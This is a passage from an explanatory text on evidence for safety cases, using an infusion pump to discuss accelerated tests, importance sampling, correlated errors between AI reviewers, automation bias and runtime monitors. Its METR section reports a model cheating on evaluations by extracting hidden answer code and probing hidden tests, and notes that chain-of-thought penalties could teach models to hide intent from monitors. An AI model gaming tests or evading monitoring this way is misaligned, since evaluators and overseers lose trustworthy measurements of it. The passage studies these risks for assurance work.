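ageing factor = 2^((test temperature − storage temperature) / 10).

At a factor of 2 per 10 °C, three months at 55 °C represent two years at 25 °C, because the 30 °C difference speeds up ageing by 2³, or 8 times. The rule assumes that heat speeds up the process that will cause failures in use, that the factor is known, and that the test does not miss another process that causes failures. If the true factor for the pump's tubing is 1.8 instead of 2, the three months represent only about 17 months.

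In the 1980s, General Electric tested a new refrigerator compressor by running about 600 of them hot for two months, which was supposed to represent five years of use. It recorded no failures. Compressors began to fail in people's kitchens soon after the launch, and the company replaced about 1.1 million of them and took a $450 million charge. By later accounts, technicians had noticed worn bearings and heat damage in compressors that counted as passes. A maker should take apart the units that survive a test, because their wear may show that the test is missing a problem.

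Software does not age, but engineers can speed up testing by feeding it inputs faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach the aviation target in about 16 days. Flight-control software already receives about ten inputs a second in flight, so testing it at that rate would save no time. The pump's alarm logic is a better candidate because lines block only occasionally, provided the simulated pressure signals resemble real ones.

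### Simulating the rare event

Engineers can also concentrate a simulation on the conditions in which failures happen. Suppose the alarm delay across pumps is normally distributed, with a mean of 52 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A delay of more than 60 seconds is more than four standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 32 in a million. Estimating this probability to within about 10 per cent by ordinary simulation takes about 3 million runs, nearly all of which produce shorter delays.

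Importance sampling draws the delays from a distribution centred on 60 seconds, so that about half the runs fail. Each failure then counts in inverse proportion to how much more often it comes up in the sample than it would in reality:

weight = probability density in the real distribution / density in the one sampled.

A run with a delay of exactly 60 seconds has a weight of e⁻⁸, so it counts as 0.00034 of a failure. The average weight, counting passes as zero, is the failure probability. About 450 runs now give the precision that previously took 3 million.

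The estimate still depends on the assumed distribution being right. If the true standard deviation is 2.5 seconds, the failure probability is 687 in a million, about 22 times the estimate. Even 450 million more runs would not reveal the error, because they would use the same wrong distribution. The maker can check the standard deviation on a few hundred pumps, but almost none of them will lie four standard deviations out, so they cannot show whether the distribution keeps its shape there. The method can also miss a whole type of failure. If the sampling favours soft tubing but the real danger is a frozen sensor, the runs may never include a frozen sensor, and the estimate will still look precise.

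In 2023 researchers at the University of Michigan reported in *Nature* that they had trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. With the weights applied, they could estimate the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. This shows that the sampling gives the same answer as the long simulation, but only data from roads can settle whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

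### Borrowing the record of a similar system

A maker may cite an earlier product's years of safe use as evidence for a new one. This assumes that the new product belongs to the same population and that people will use it under the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini quantify the difficulty with the first assumption. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes out of nine, the chance of failure is therefore still 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Even this figure may be too low, because there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

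A good operating record may not carry over when the software or its operating conditions change. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until January 1990, when a large outage followed a faulty software update. Their record came from the previous version of the software. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a change in conditions. On its first flight, in 1996, it used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, a number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

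Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's driving record still counts after a software update. If the car has driven the 69 million miles it needed and its maker is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the original needed. It can need more because the maker's strong belief that the design had reached its safety goal applied only to the old version. Most of the old evidence can therefore still apply after a small, well-understood change, but very little may apply after a neural network is retrained.

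### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine often replaces a rare or slow outcome with an earlier measurement, called a surrogate endpoint (unrelated to surrogate models). This assumes that a treatment's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the outcome. The assumption has held up well for HIV drugs. Drugs that keep the amount of virus in the blood low also prevent AIDS and death, so regulators can approve a new one without waiting years to count deaths.

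The best-known failure involved encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Patients who have many of these beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed the drugs widely before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo. In the trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The extra beats were a good sign of who was at risk, but suppressing them did not remove the risk, and the drugs themselves caused deaths.

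An infusion pump uses pressure as an indirect sign of whether the drug is reaching the patient, so its alarm misses infiltration. Before relying on any such measurement, the maker should list the ways it could stay normal while the patient comes to harm.

### An AI system's own estimate

An AI system given the design files, test logs and complaints about older pumps might estimate that the alarm misses one blocked line in a million. Checking this directly would take about 3 million failure-free tests, as many as the maker would need without the estimate.

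A good record on similar questions could be a reason to trust the system's estimate, but such a record is hard to build for rare events. The system might have been right about dozens of devices that fail once in 100 or once in 1,000 demands, which others could check by counting failures. Butler and Finelli warned that experiments at moderate failure rates can show that a reliability model is wrong but not that it is right about far lower rates, and the same limit applies to the system's record.

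Pooling results from many devices can support an average failure rate, but the maker of one device needs evidence about that device. Suppose the AI system estimates that each of 1,000 pump models will miss one blockage in a million, and each model then handles 3,000 blockages without a miss. The 3 million successes support the estimate as an average. But a model that misses blockages 300 times as often as estimated would still have about a 40 per cent chance of handling its own 3,000 without a miss.

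The worst-case formula depends on y, the failure rate the AI system claims, and x, the chance that the claim is wrong. Asking a model for a smaller y is easy but barely changes the worst case, so it would be more useful to establish that x is small. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that x is no more than 1 per cent would take 299 such claims, all found to be true, and confirming each one would require long operation of a different device. Until such a record exists, an AI system's estimate of a rare failure rate can help engineers decide what to test first, but they should not enter it in the safety case as evidence of the rate.

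### Searching for failures

AI systems are more useful for finding particular failures. A system might try thousands of combinations of flow, temperature and key presses, learn which come closest to silencing the alarm, and find one that does. A technician can then easily confirm the defect by repeating that combination on a real pump.

However, engineers cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of defects found alone. If the search finds 12 failing combinations in 10,000 attempts, it does not follow that the pump fails in 0.12 per cent of uses, because the search deliberately looked where failures were likely. Those 12 combinations might come up once a week on a busy ward or never in the life of the product. To calculate the rate, engineers would need to know how often each combination occurs in use and how often the pump fails in ways the search missed.

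Fixing many defects may hardly improve the pump's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. An AI search could remove hundreds of such faults without noticeably changing the failure rate, while one missed fault that often causes failures would continue to harm patients. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier failure-free tests no longer count in full.

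A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It is evidence of a fault-free program only to the extent that the search would have found a fault if there were one. Engineers can estimate this by planting known faults and counting how many the search detects. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent doubt that the alarm software is fault-free, and the search finds 80 per cent of the planted faults but no real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the doubt falls to

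(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

If the software then passes 1,000 randomly chosen demands, the worst-case chance that the next one fails is about 8 in a million, compared with 39 in a million without the search. The search could not replace the random tests, because on its own it leaves a worst-case chance of 2.2 per cent. The gain disappears if the planted faults were easier to find than real ones. That is likely if another language model wrote them, because it would tend to plant the kinds of mistake that such models can already find.

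## How much several checks add up to

A language model that plants faults and another that looks for them can share blind spots, and so can other pairs of checks. Suppose a language model reviews the pump's safety file, an engineer reviews it afterwards, and each of them alone would miss 10 per cent of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the engineer misses 10 per cent of what the model missed, and 1 per cent of the errors get past both. If the engineer misses 60 per cent of what the model missed, the share is

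0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent. The engineer's overall miss rate can still be 10 per cent, as long as the engineer misses only about 4 per cent of the errors that the model caught. The two separate miss rates therefore reveal nothing about the overlap.

Two checks can make the same mistake because they share a source, data, training or an assumption. This is called a common-cause error. The maker can measure the overlap by running both checks on a file of known errors. If the file has 200 errors, the model misses 20 and the engineer catches only 8 of those 20, then 12 errors, or 6 per cent, get past both. This estimate is rough, since the engineer's true miss rate on errors the model misses could be anywhere between about 36 and 81 per cent, but it is better than assuming the two reviewers are independent.

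### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs that Butler and Finelli cited against majority voting. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that the students worked from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then more than 99 per cent of a million further tests. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of those million tests, whereas their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

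About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The programs were small and solved a single problem, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

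*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

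Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of all possible groups never failed. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it their average would be 173. Voting worked well against that program because the other two members of its group could outvote it, but when two programs in a group shared a mistake, they outvoted the one that was right.

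### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

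More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined value in independent judges is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The results below are for 400 pairs of responses. "Frontier" models are the most capable commercial ones, and "open" models are smaller ones that anyone can download.

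| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but when one of them is wrong, each of the others has about a 60 per cent chance of being wrong too, given an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56. This is the same overlap as in the example of the model and the engineer. Adding more judges of this kind would help little, because the formula cannot give more than 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 here. The five open models made different mistakes from the frontier models, but many more of them, so the vote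 of all eleven was less accurate than the vote of the best three.

Wrong reference answers might explain some of this overlap, since three judges who all disagreed with a wrong reference answer would be marked wrong even if they were right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined that possibility for rough numerical estimates, a different task. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly.

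Voting can even do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models disagree, a person should look up the answer instead of counting votes. Swedish railway engineers used the same principle in a signalling system that Knight and Leveson mention, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned them red. This protects against a mistake in one program unless the other makes the same mistake.

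A different model may still make a better second reviewer than the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from pairing different models. Song also had no raw output for the Claude reviews, which makes them harder to verify.

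### Where shared errors come from

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures of 1986 partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way. Knight and Leveson had ruled this out because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier team found its ambiguities. They suspected instead that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistake. In the 2026 repeat, Ron and colleagues traced a few shared failures to ambiguous wording about angles, but the circle mistake was an error of geometry. A clearer specification is therefore worth having, but it will not make two programs independent.

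Checks on the pump could share a mistake for several other reasons.

| What the checks share | How both could be wrong | A check that does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two surrogate models learn from the same simulation, which is inaccurate for soft tubing | Clamp the line on the bench |
| Documents | An engineer and a language model both take the tubing's stiffness from a data sheet with a misprint | Stretch a sample of the tubing |
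| Assumption | The simulation and the bench test both put the pump level with the patient | Repeat the test with the pump mounted higher |
| Organisation | One manager with a launch date to meet appoints both reviewers | Use an assessor who does not answer to that manager |

The assumption that the pump and patient are at the same height matters because the pressure at a pump mounted above the patient starts lower. The pressure then takes longer to reach the alarm threshold, so the alarm comes later. A hundred bench tests with the pump at patient height would agree with the simulation but would not show this delay.

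Replacing one language model with another company's may remove none of these shared causes, since both models would read the same data sheet. Critical industries specify how independent a check must be. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the required technical and organisational separation between developers and verifiers depends on how critical the system is. For each important claim, a pump maker could list what the checks have in common and add a check that doesn't share the most worrying one.

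### Reviewers who have seen the answer

A human reviewer can adopt the model's error by reading its answer. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

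Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in 1999 among students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced most of the events that needed a response but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

The useful figure for a safety case is how often the reviewer catches the AI system's errors. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time may be right far less often when the system is wrong, which is when the review matters. Better models can lower the detection rate, because their errors are rarer and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a visual search experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one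 image in a hundred did. An engineer who has read 300 correct sentences may well miss a wrong leak rate in the next one.

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The design therefore protects people from bad advice but also makes them ignore some good advice. That trade-off is reasonable in a safety case, where the engineer's judgement is supposed to count as separate evidence. Someone can still compare the two answers and resolve the differences.

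An engineer can look up the dozen values that matter most, such as the alarm threshold and the lowest permitted flow, and write them down before opening the drafted document.

Planted errors can test a human reviewer as well as an AI search. Airports use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the operator notices. Suppose the pump's maker plants 40 wrong values in a safety file, and the reviewer finds 28, or 70 per cent, along with 14 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the file had about 14/0.70 = 20 real errors, and about 6 remain. The planted errors should resemble the model's actual mistakes, such as a limit from the wrong reactor or a number from an outdated document. They should also be rare, because frequent ones make reviewers more alert than usual. Somebody must keep a list of the planted errors and remove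 them all before the file goes to the regulator.

### When a system can practise on the check

A check also loses value when the system that proposes a result has had many chances to pass it. Suppose a simulated alarm test wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad designs. If an engineer submits one bad design, it has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If an AI system submits 300 different bad designs, the chance that at least one passes is

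1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The test has not changed, but a maker who sees only the winning design would greatly overestimate what the pass means. The safety case should therefore state how many designs the system tried.

Training a system against the test weakens the test more than selecting designs with it does, because the system learns what gets past it. Suppose good designs pass 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 1 per cent. If nobody used the test to select a design, a pass multiplies the odds that the design is good by 0.95/0.01, or 95. If the system has learned to produce bad designs that also pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A sound proof checker avoids this problem, but a simulation, a language model acting as judge and a tired reviewer all have errors that a search can find.

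METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had this difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half of the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts.

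| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible choice for a safety case, since a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But that figure still depends on the evaluators having detected the cheating. Leaving out the attempts with cheating is not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limits.

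The same report explains why detecting bad behaviour can be reassuring. OpenAI had refrained from training the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat might teach it to keep cheating without writing down the intention. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to evade the monitoring. For the same reason, a pump maker should keep at least one test out of the AI system's reach, use it only on the final design, and not reuse it if the design fails and the system gets another try. The hidden tests in METR's tasks show that telling a system not to look at a test is not enough if it can access the files.

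The evaluation also had limited organisational independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How doubts combine up the argument

Several checks of one claim reduce doubt, but a case that needs many claims accumulates it. Suppose the top claim about the pump depends on 20 smaller claims, all of them necessary, and engineers are 99 per cent sure of each. The doubt left at the top can be as much as

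20 × 1% = 20%.

This limit holds however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If the 20 claims are independent, the total doubt is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. If they can only be false together, because of one shared mistake, the total doubt is 1 per cent. Shared errors therefore reduce the total doubt about a chain of claims if the separate doubts stay the same, although they make two checks of the same claim less valuable.

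The 20 per cent is the chance that at least one claim in the argument is false, not the chance that the pump is dangerous. If the claim about nurses' response times is false, patients may still come to no harm, but the maker no longer has grounds for saying so. To get the total down to 5 per cent without assuming anything about how the claims are related, engineers would need to be 99.75 per cent sure of each. The sum also leaves out doubt about the steps between claims, such as whether the 20 claims are enough to establish the top claim even if they are all true.

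### Counting defeaters, refuting them or calculating a number

Assurance specialists disagree about whether to express confidence in a safety case as a number. Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, reports how many of the known defeaters, or doubts, the engineers have eliminated. If they have eliminated eight of ten, confidence in the claim is "eight out of ten", which is a count and not a probability of 80 per cent. Reviewers can see exactly which doubts remain. However, the count treats a trivial doubt and a fatal one alike, and a language model can easily produce 90 trivial doubts. Eliminating all of these would raise the count to 98 out of 100 while the two original doubts remained.

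Bloomfield and Rushby call their own approach Assurance 2.0. It aims for an "indefeasible" case, one in which the engineers have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they expect no new information to change the decision. The argument must be logically sound, with no defeater left unresolved, before it is worth estimating probabilities, for instance by adding up doubts as above. Two unresolved defeaters would therefore hold up the pump's case whatever the doubts added up to. The approach also considers how critical the decision is, as well as how critical the system is. A mistaken decision to sell the pump worldwide would affect far more patients than a mistaken decision to run a supervised trial of the same pump on one ward, and would be harder to reverse.

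This standard has the same weakness as hazard lists, because nobody can see what everyone missed. "Indefeasible" is therefore a judgement about how well people searched. If the engineers and models share blind spots, their search deserves less credit than its length suggests.

Numerical methods calculate confidence in the top claim from estimates for the parts. Some use Bayesian networks, in which engineers state how likely each claim is for every combination of true and false claims below it. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief between "true", "false" and "don't know". Reviewers can use the calculation to see which piece of evidence would reduce the doubt most, and they have to state assumptions that a written argument can leave vague.

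Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and objected that the methods lack validation. Supporters typically offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, without a controlled experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. A crude method that averages confidence over the claims shows how this can happen. If engineers are 99 per cent sure of 19 necessary claims and know that the twentieth is false, the average is still 94 per cent, although the argument has failed.

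Validation would be slow because, as with an AI system's own estimates, supporting a 99 per cent rating would take a record of about 300 cases that all proved right. Conservative Bayesian inference needs fewer estimates than a full network, but engineers still have to defend the ones it uses. Until somebody has such a record, adding up doubts is more useful for rejecting a case than for accepting one. If 20 optimistic estimates still leave 20 per cent doubt, the case needs more work, but a total of 1 per cent may just reflect estimates that are too optimistic.

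### Grading claims and evidence separately

In *Assessing a Safety Case* (2025), Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo propose grading the parts of a safety case instead of calculating a probability for the whole. They assess each claim for two kinds of support. Procedural support means the company has formally specified a process for achieving what the claim states. Implementation support means the company can show it applied that process. They also grade the status of each piece of evidence separately from how well it supports the claim.

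Procedural support for the pump's 60-second claim would include a written method for clamping the line, with flow rates and acceptance limits. Implementation support would include records showing that technicians followed the method on pumps like those for sale. A maker with an excellent procedure and no test records would do well on procedural support and badly on implementation support, a gap that a single score might hide. Assessing the evidence separately could show that a bench report, though relevant to the claim, was still a draft.

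Grading procedure and implementation separately suits machine-proposed results, because language models are good at writing procedures. A model could write a convincing clamping method in a minute and raise the procedural grade, but only technicians at a bench can produce the records needed for the implementation grade. The maker should be suspicious if AI drafting raises procedural grades across the whole case while implementation grades do not change.

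Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve, and describe the method as "not conclusive on its own". The grades measure how well the company has supported a claim, not how likely the claim is to be false, so they can't be added up like probabilities of error. Two claims with good grades may also rely on the same faulty timer. Internal graders work for the same company as the people who wrote the case, so a company that wants outsiders to rely on the grades could have an independent assessor regrade a random sample of claims without seeing the original grades.

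## Releasing a system while evidence is still missing

Even after combining all its evidence, a maker may be unable to support the claim it wanted to make. With the softer tubing, the pump's alarm delay at 30 ml/h could be as long as 64 seconds, longer than the 60 seconds claimed. The maker can keep testing, or it can release the pump for a narrower use that the evidence already covers, add protection in case something goes wrong, and gather the missing evidence from pumps in hospitals.

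### Claiming only what the evidence covers

At 39 ml/h technicians measured a delay of 46 seconds, and the delay gets shorter as the flow rises. The maker can therefore defend the claim from 39 ml/h upwards while it works on the lower rates. A restricted claim states limits of this kind, the assumptions behind them, who is responsible and when the claim lapses. For the pump it might look like this (the details are invented):

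| Part of the claim | Pump with the softer tubing |
|---|---|
| Flow | 39 ml/h or more |
| Dose | At most 50 ml in any hour |
| Patients | Adults |
| Sites | Four wards whose nurses the maker has trained |
| Assumption | The pump is level with the patient |
| Owner | A named engineer who reads the alarm logs every week |
| Expiry | After six months, unless the owner renews the claim with new evidence |
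| Withdrawal | One alarm later than 60 seconds, or any change to the tubing's plastic |

Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Software can block rates below 39 ml/h, but the pump has no data on the patient's age or its own mounting height. For the age and height limits, the maker depends on staff following a label and should expect that some won't.

An expiry date ends a temporary claim even if nobody acts. Without one, the claim can last for years, because someone has to decide to end it. The maker should also set the withdrawal condition before launch, because once the pump is selling, somebody will find an excuse for any single late alarm.

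A good record within the limits is only weak evidence of safety outside them. Six months without trouble on four wards with trained nurses would not show that the pump is safe on a ward where nurses haven't had the training, let alone for children. The maker needs separate evidence for each limit before relaxing it.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed a nonbinding framework that takes a similar approach to AI agents that do clinical work. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". Doctors and hospitals would define what an agent may do and who oversees it, then keep reviewing both.

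### A monitor for the dose limit

Suppose the maker also wants a neural network to adjust the flow as the patient's condition changes. Nobody can test the network on every patient, but engineers can add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that watches the system in operation and takes over when a limit is crossed. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one based on the older 747's.

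In the pump, the monitor would enforce the limit of 50 ml in any hour:

1. Every second, the network proposes a flow rate.
2. The monitor reads its own counter on the motor and adds up the volume delivered over the past hour.
3. If the total is below a trip point, the monitor passes the proposed rate to the motor.
4. If the total reaches the trip point, the monitor disconnects the network, sounds an alarm and switches to a fallback rate of 1 ml/h, which is just enough to keep the vein open.
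5. The network stays disconnected until a nurse has checked the patient.

The trip point has to be lower than 50 ml because the switch takes time. If the motor can run at 1,200 ml/h, it delivers 1 ml every 3 seconds. Suppose the monitor and motor need 3 seconds to react. The fallback can then add another 1 ml over the following hour, so

trip point = 50 − 1 − 1 = 48 ml.

The monitor enforces the limit whatever rate the network proposes, and engineers can prove the monitor's logic correct in a proof assistant. The safety case therefore needs no claim about how often the network is right.

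However, the argument covers only one kind of harm. This monitor will not react if the network delivers too little of the drug. If a nurse hangs a bag with ten times the usual concentration, the patient can receive a tenfold overdose without the monitor tripping.

In December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a related design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

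### What the monitor leaves to measure

The 3-second reaction time depends on the hardware, so technicians have to measure it, including with a low battery and a busy processor. If the true figure is 30 seconds, the pump could deliver 10 ml before the switch, and the trip point would have to fall to 39 ml to prevent overdoses. A pump correctly delivering 39 ml/h would then trip, interrupting proper treatment.

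Missed detections also need measuring. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an overdose gets through once in a million hours. But if 5 per cent of the network's errors come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the monitor, overdoses get through about once in 20,000 hours. The monitor therefore needs its own counter. Showing that the monitor misses at most one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, but technicians can run them on a bench, where no patient is at risk.

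The fallback may itself be dangerous. Dropping to 1 ml/h does little harm if the drug is an antibiotic, but it could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug that wears off in two minutes. The safety case also claims that the pump raises the alarm for a blocked line within 60 seconds, but that claim applies only at 39 ml/h or above. At 1 ml/h, the alarm takes 24 minutes even with the original tubing. Engineers who checked each claim separately might not notice the conflict.

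If the fallback is a person, the maker has to test that person's reactions too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The fallback was a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. A demonstration with an alert driver would not have revealed this weakness. To find it, Uber would have had to measure drivers' attention over long, uneventful shifts.

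### How large the next stage may be

In a staged release, the maker starts with a few hospitals and adds more if nothing goes wrong. After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, by the formula for failure-free tests. If the next stage has m uses, the expected number of failures could be as high as

m × 3/n.

After 3,000 blocked lines without a missed alarm, the expected number of failures could be as high as 3 in a next stage of the same size, and 30 in a stage ten times larger. These figures depend only on the ratio of the two stages' sizes, so a maker that has 300,000 clean uses and plans another 3 million also has to allow for 30.

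Releasing a system in smaller stages limits the harm but takes longer. If each stage adds as many uses as the system has already had, the maker needs ten stages to get from 3,000 uses to 3 million, with up to 3 expected failures in each. If each stage adds ten times as many uses as the system has already had, three stages are enough, with up to 30 expected failures in each.

These are upper limits, and a good alarm may get through every stage without a failure. The maker can also stop a stage early, but only once it knows about a failure. Suppose the alarm misses one blockage in 1,000 and the hospitals have a total of 500 blockages a week. If reports take six weeks to arrive, the alarm will miss blockages in about three more patients before the maker hears about the first.

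### Confidence from past safe operation

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini examined how much confidence a cautious early release of a self-driving car can justify. They found the practice broadly sound under the right conditions. They aimed for moderate confidence that the next period of operation will be free of accidents, which is much easier to reach than proof of a very low accident rate.

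A simple version of the reasoning uses the worst-case method that engineers apply to rare failures. Suppose they have a doubt of x that the alarm software is free of faults. If it does have a fault, let s be the chance that the fault stays hidden throughout the first n uses. After a clean first stage, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

x × s × (1 − s) / [(1 − x) + x × s].

If the doubt is 10 per cent, this chance is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever the value of s. It is highest when s is about one half, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and one that causes very rare failures will probably stay hidden in the next stage too. If the next stage is ten times as large, the limit rises to 7.3 per cent.

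The 3/n bound allows for three expected failures in the same situation. The difference comes entirely from the engineers' 90 per cent belief that the software has no faults, so if they can't defend that belief, they should plan for three failures. The result also requires that the software and its use stay the same and that somebody notices every failure. Expanding to new hospitals could break both conditions.

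### FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises the question of how much evidence can wait until after release. It covers only AI inside a device, is neither draft nor final guidance, and changes no rules.

FDA proposes to place each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing the user, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

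| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Suggests a change to a long-acting insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make the function less directive. FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient.

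Generative AI accepts open-ended input, so nobody can test every case. FDA's answer is to assess competency, much as medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without facing every possible patient. Makers would first run the finished device through benchmarks of safety, clinical skill and reliability across different users, and of its ability to carry out tasks in several steps if it does so. They would then confirm the results in one or more of these ways, in rising order of rigour:

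- testing on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs on live cases but staff don't see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of its output on real cases
- a prospective clinical study.

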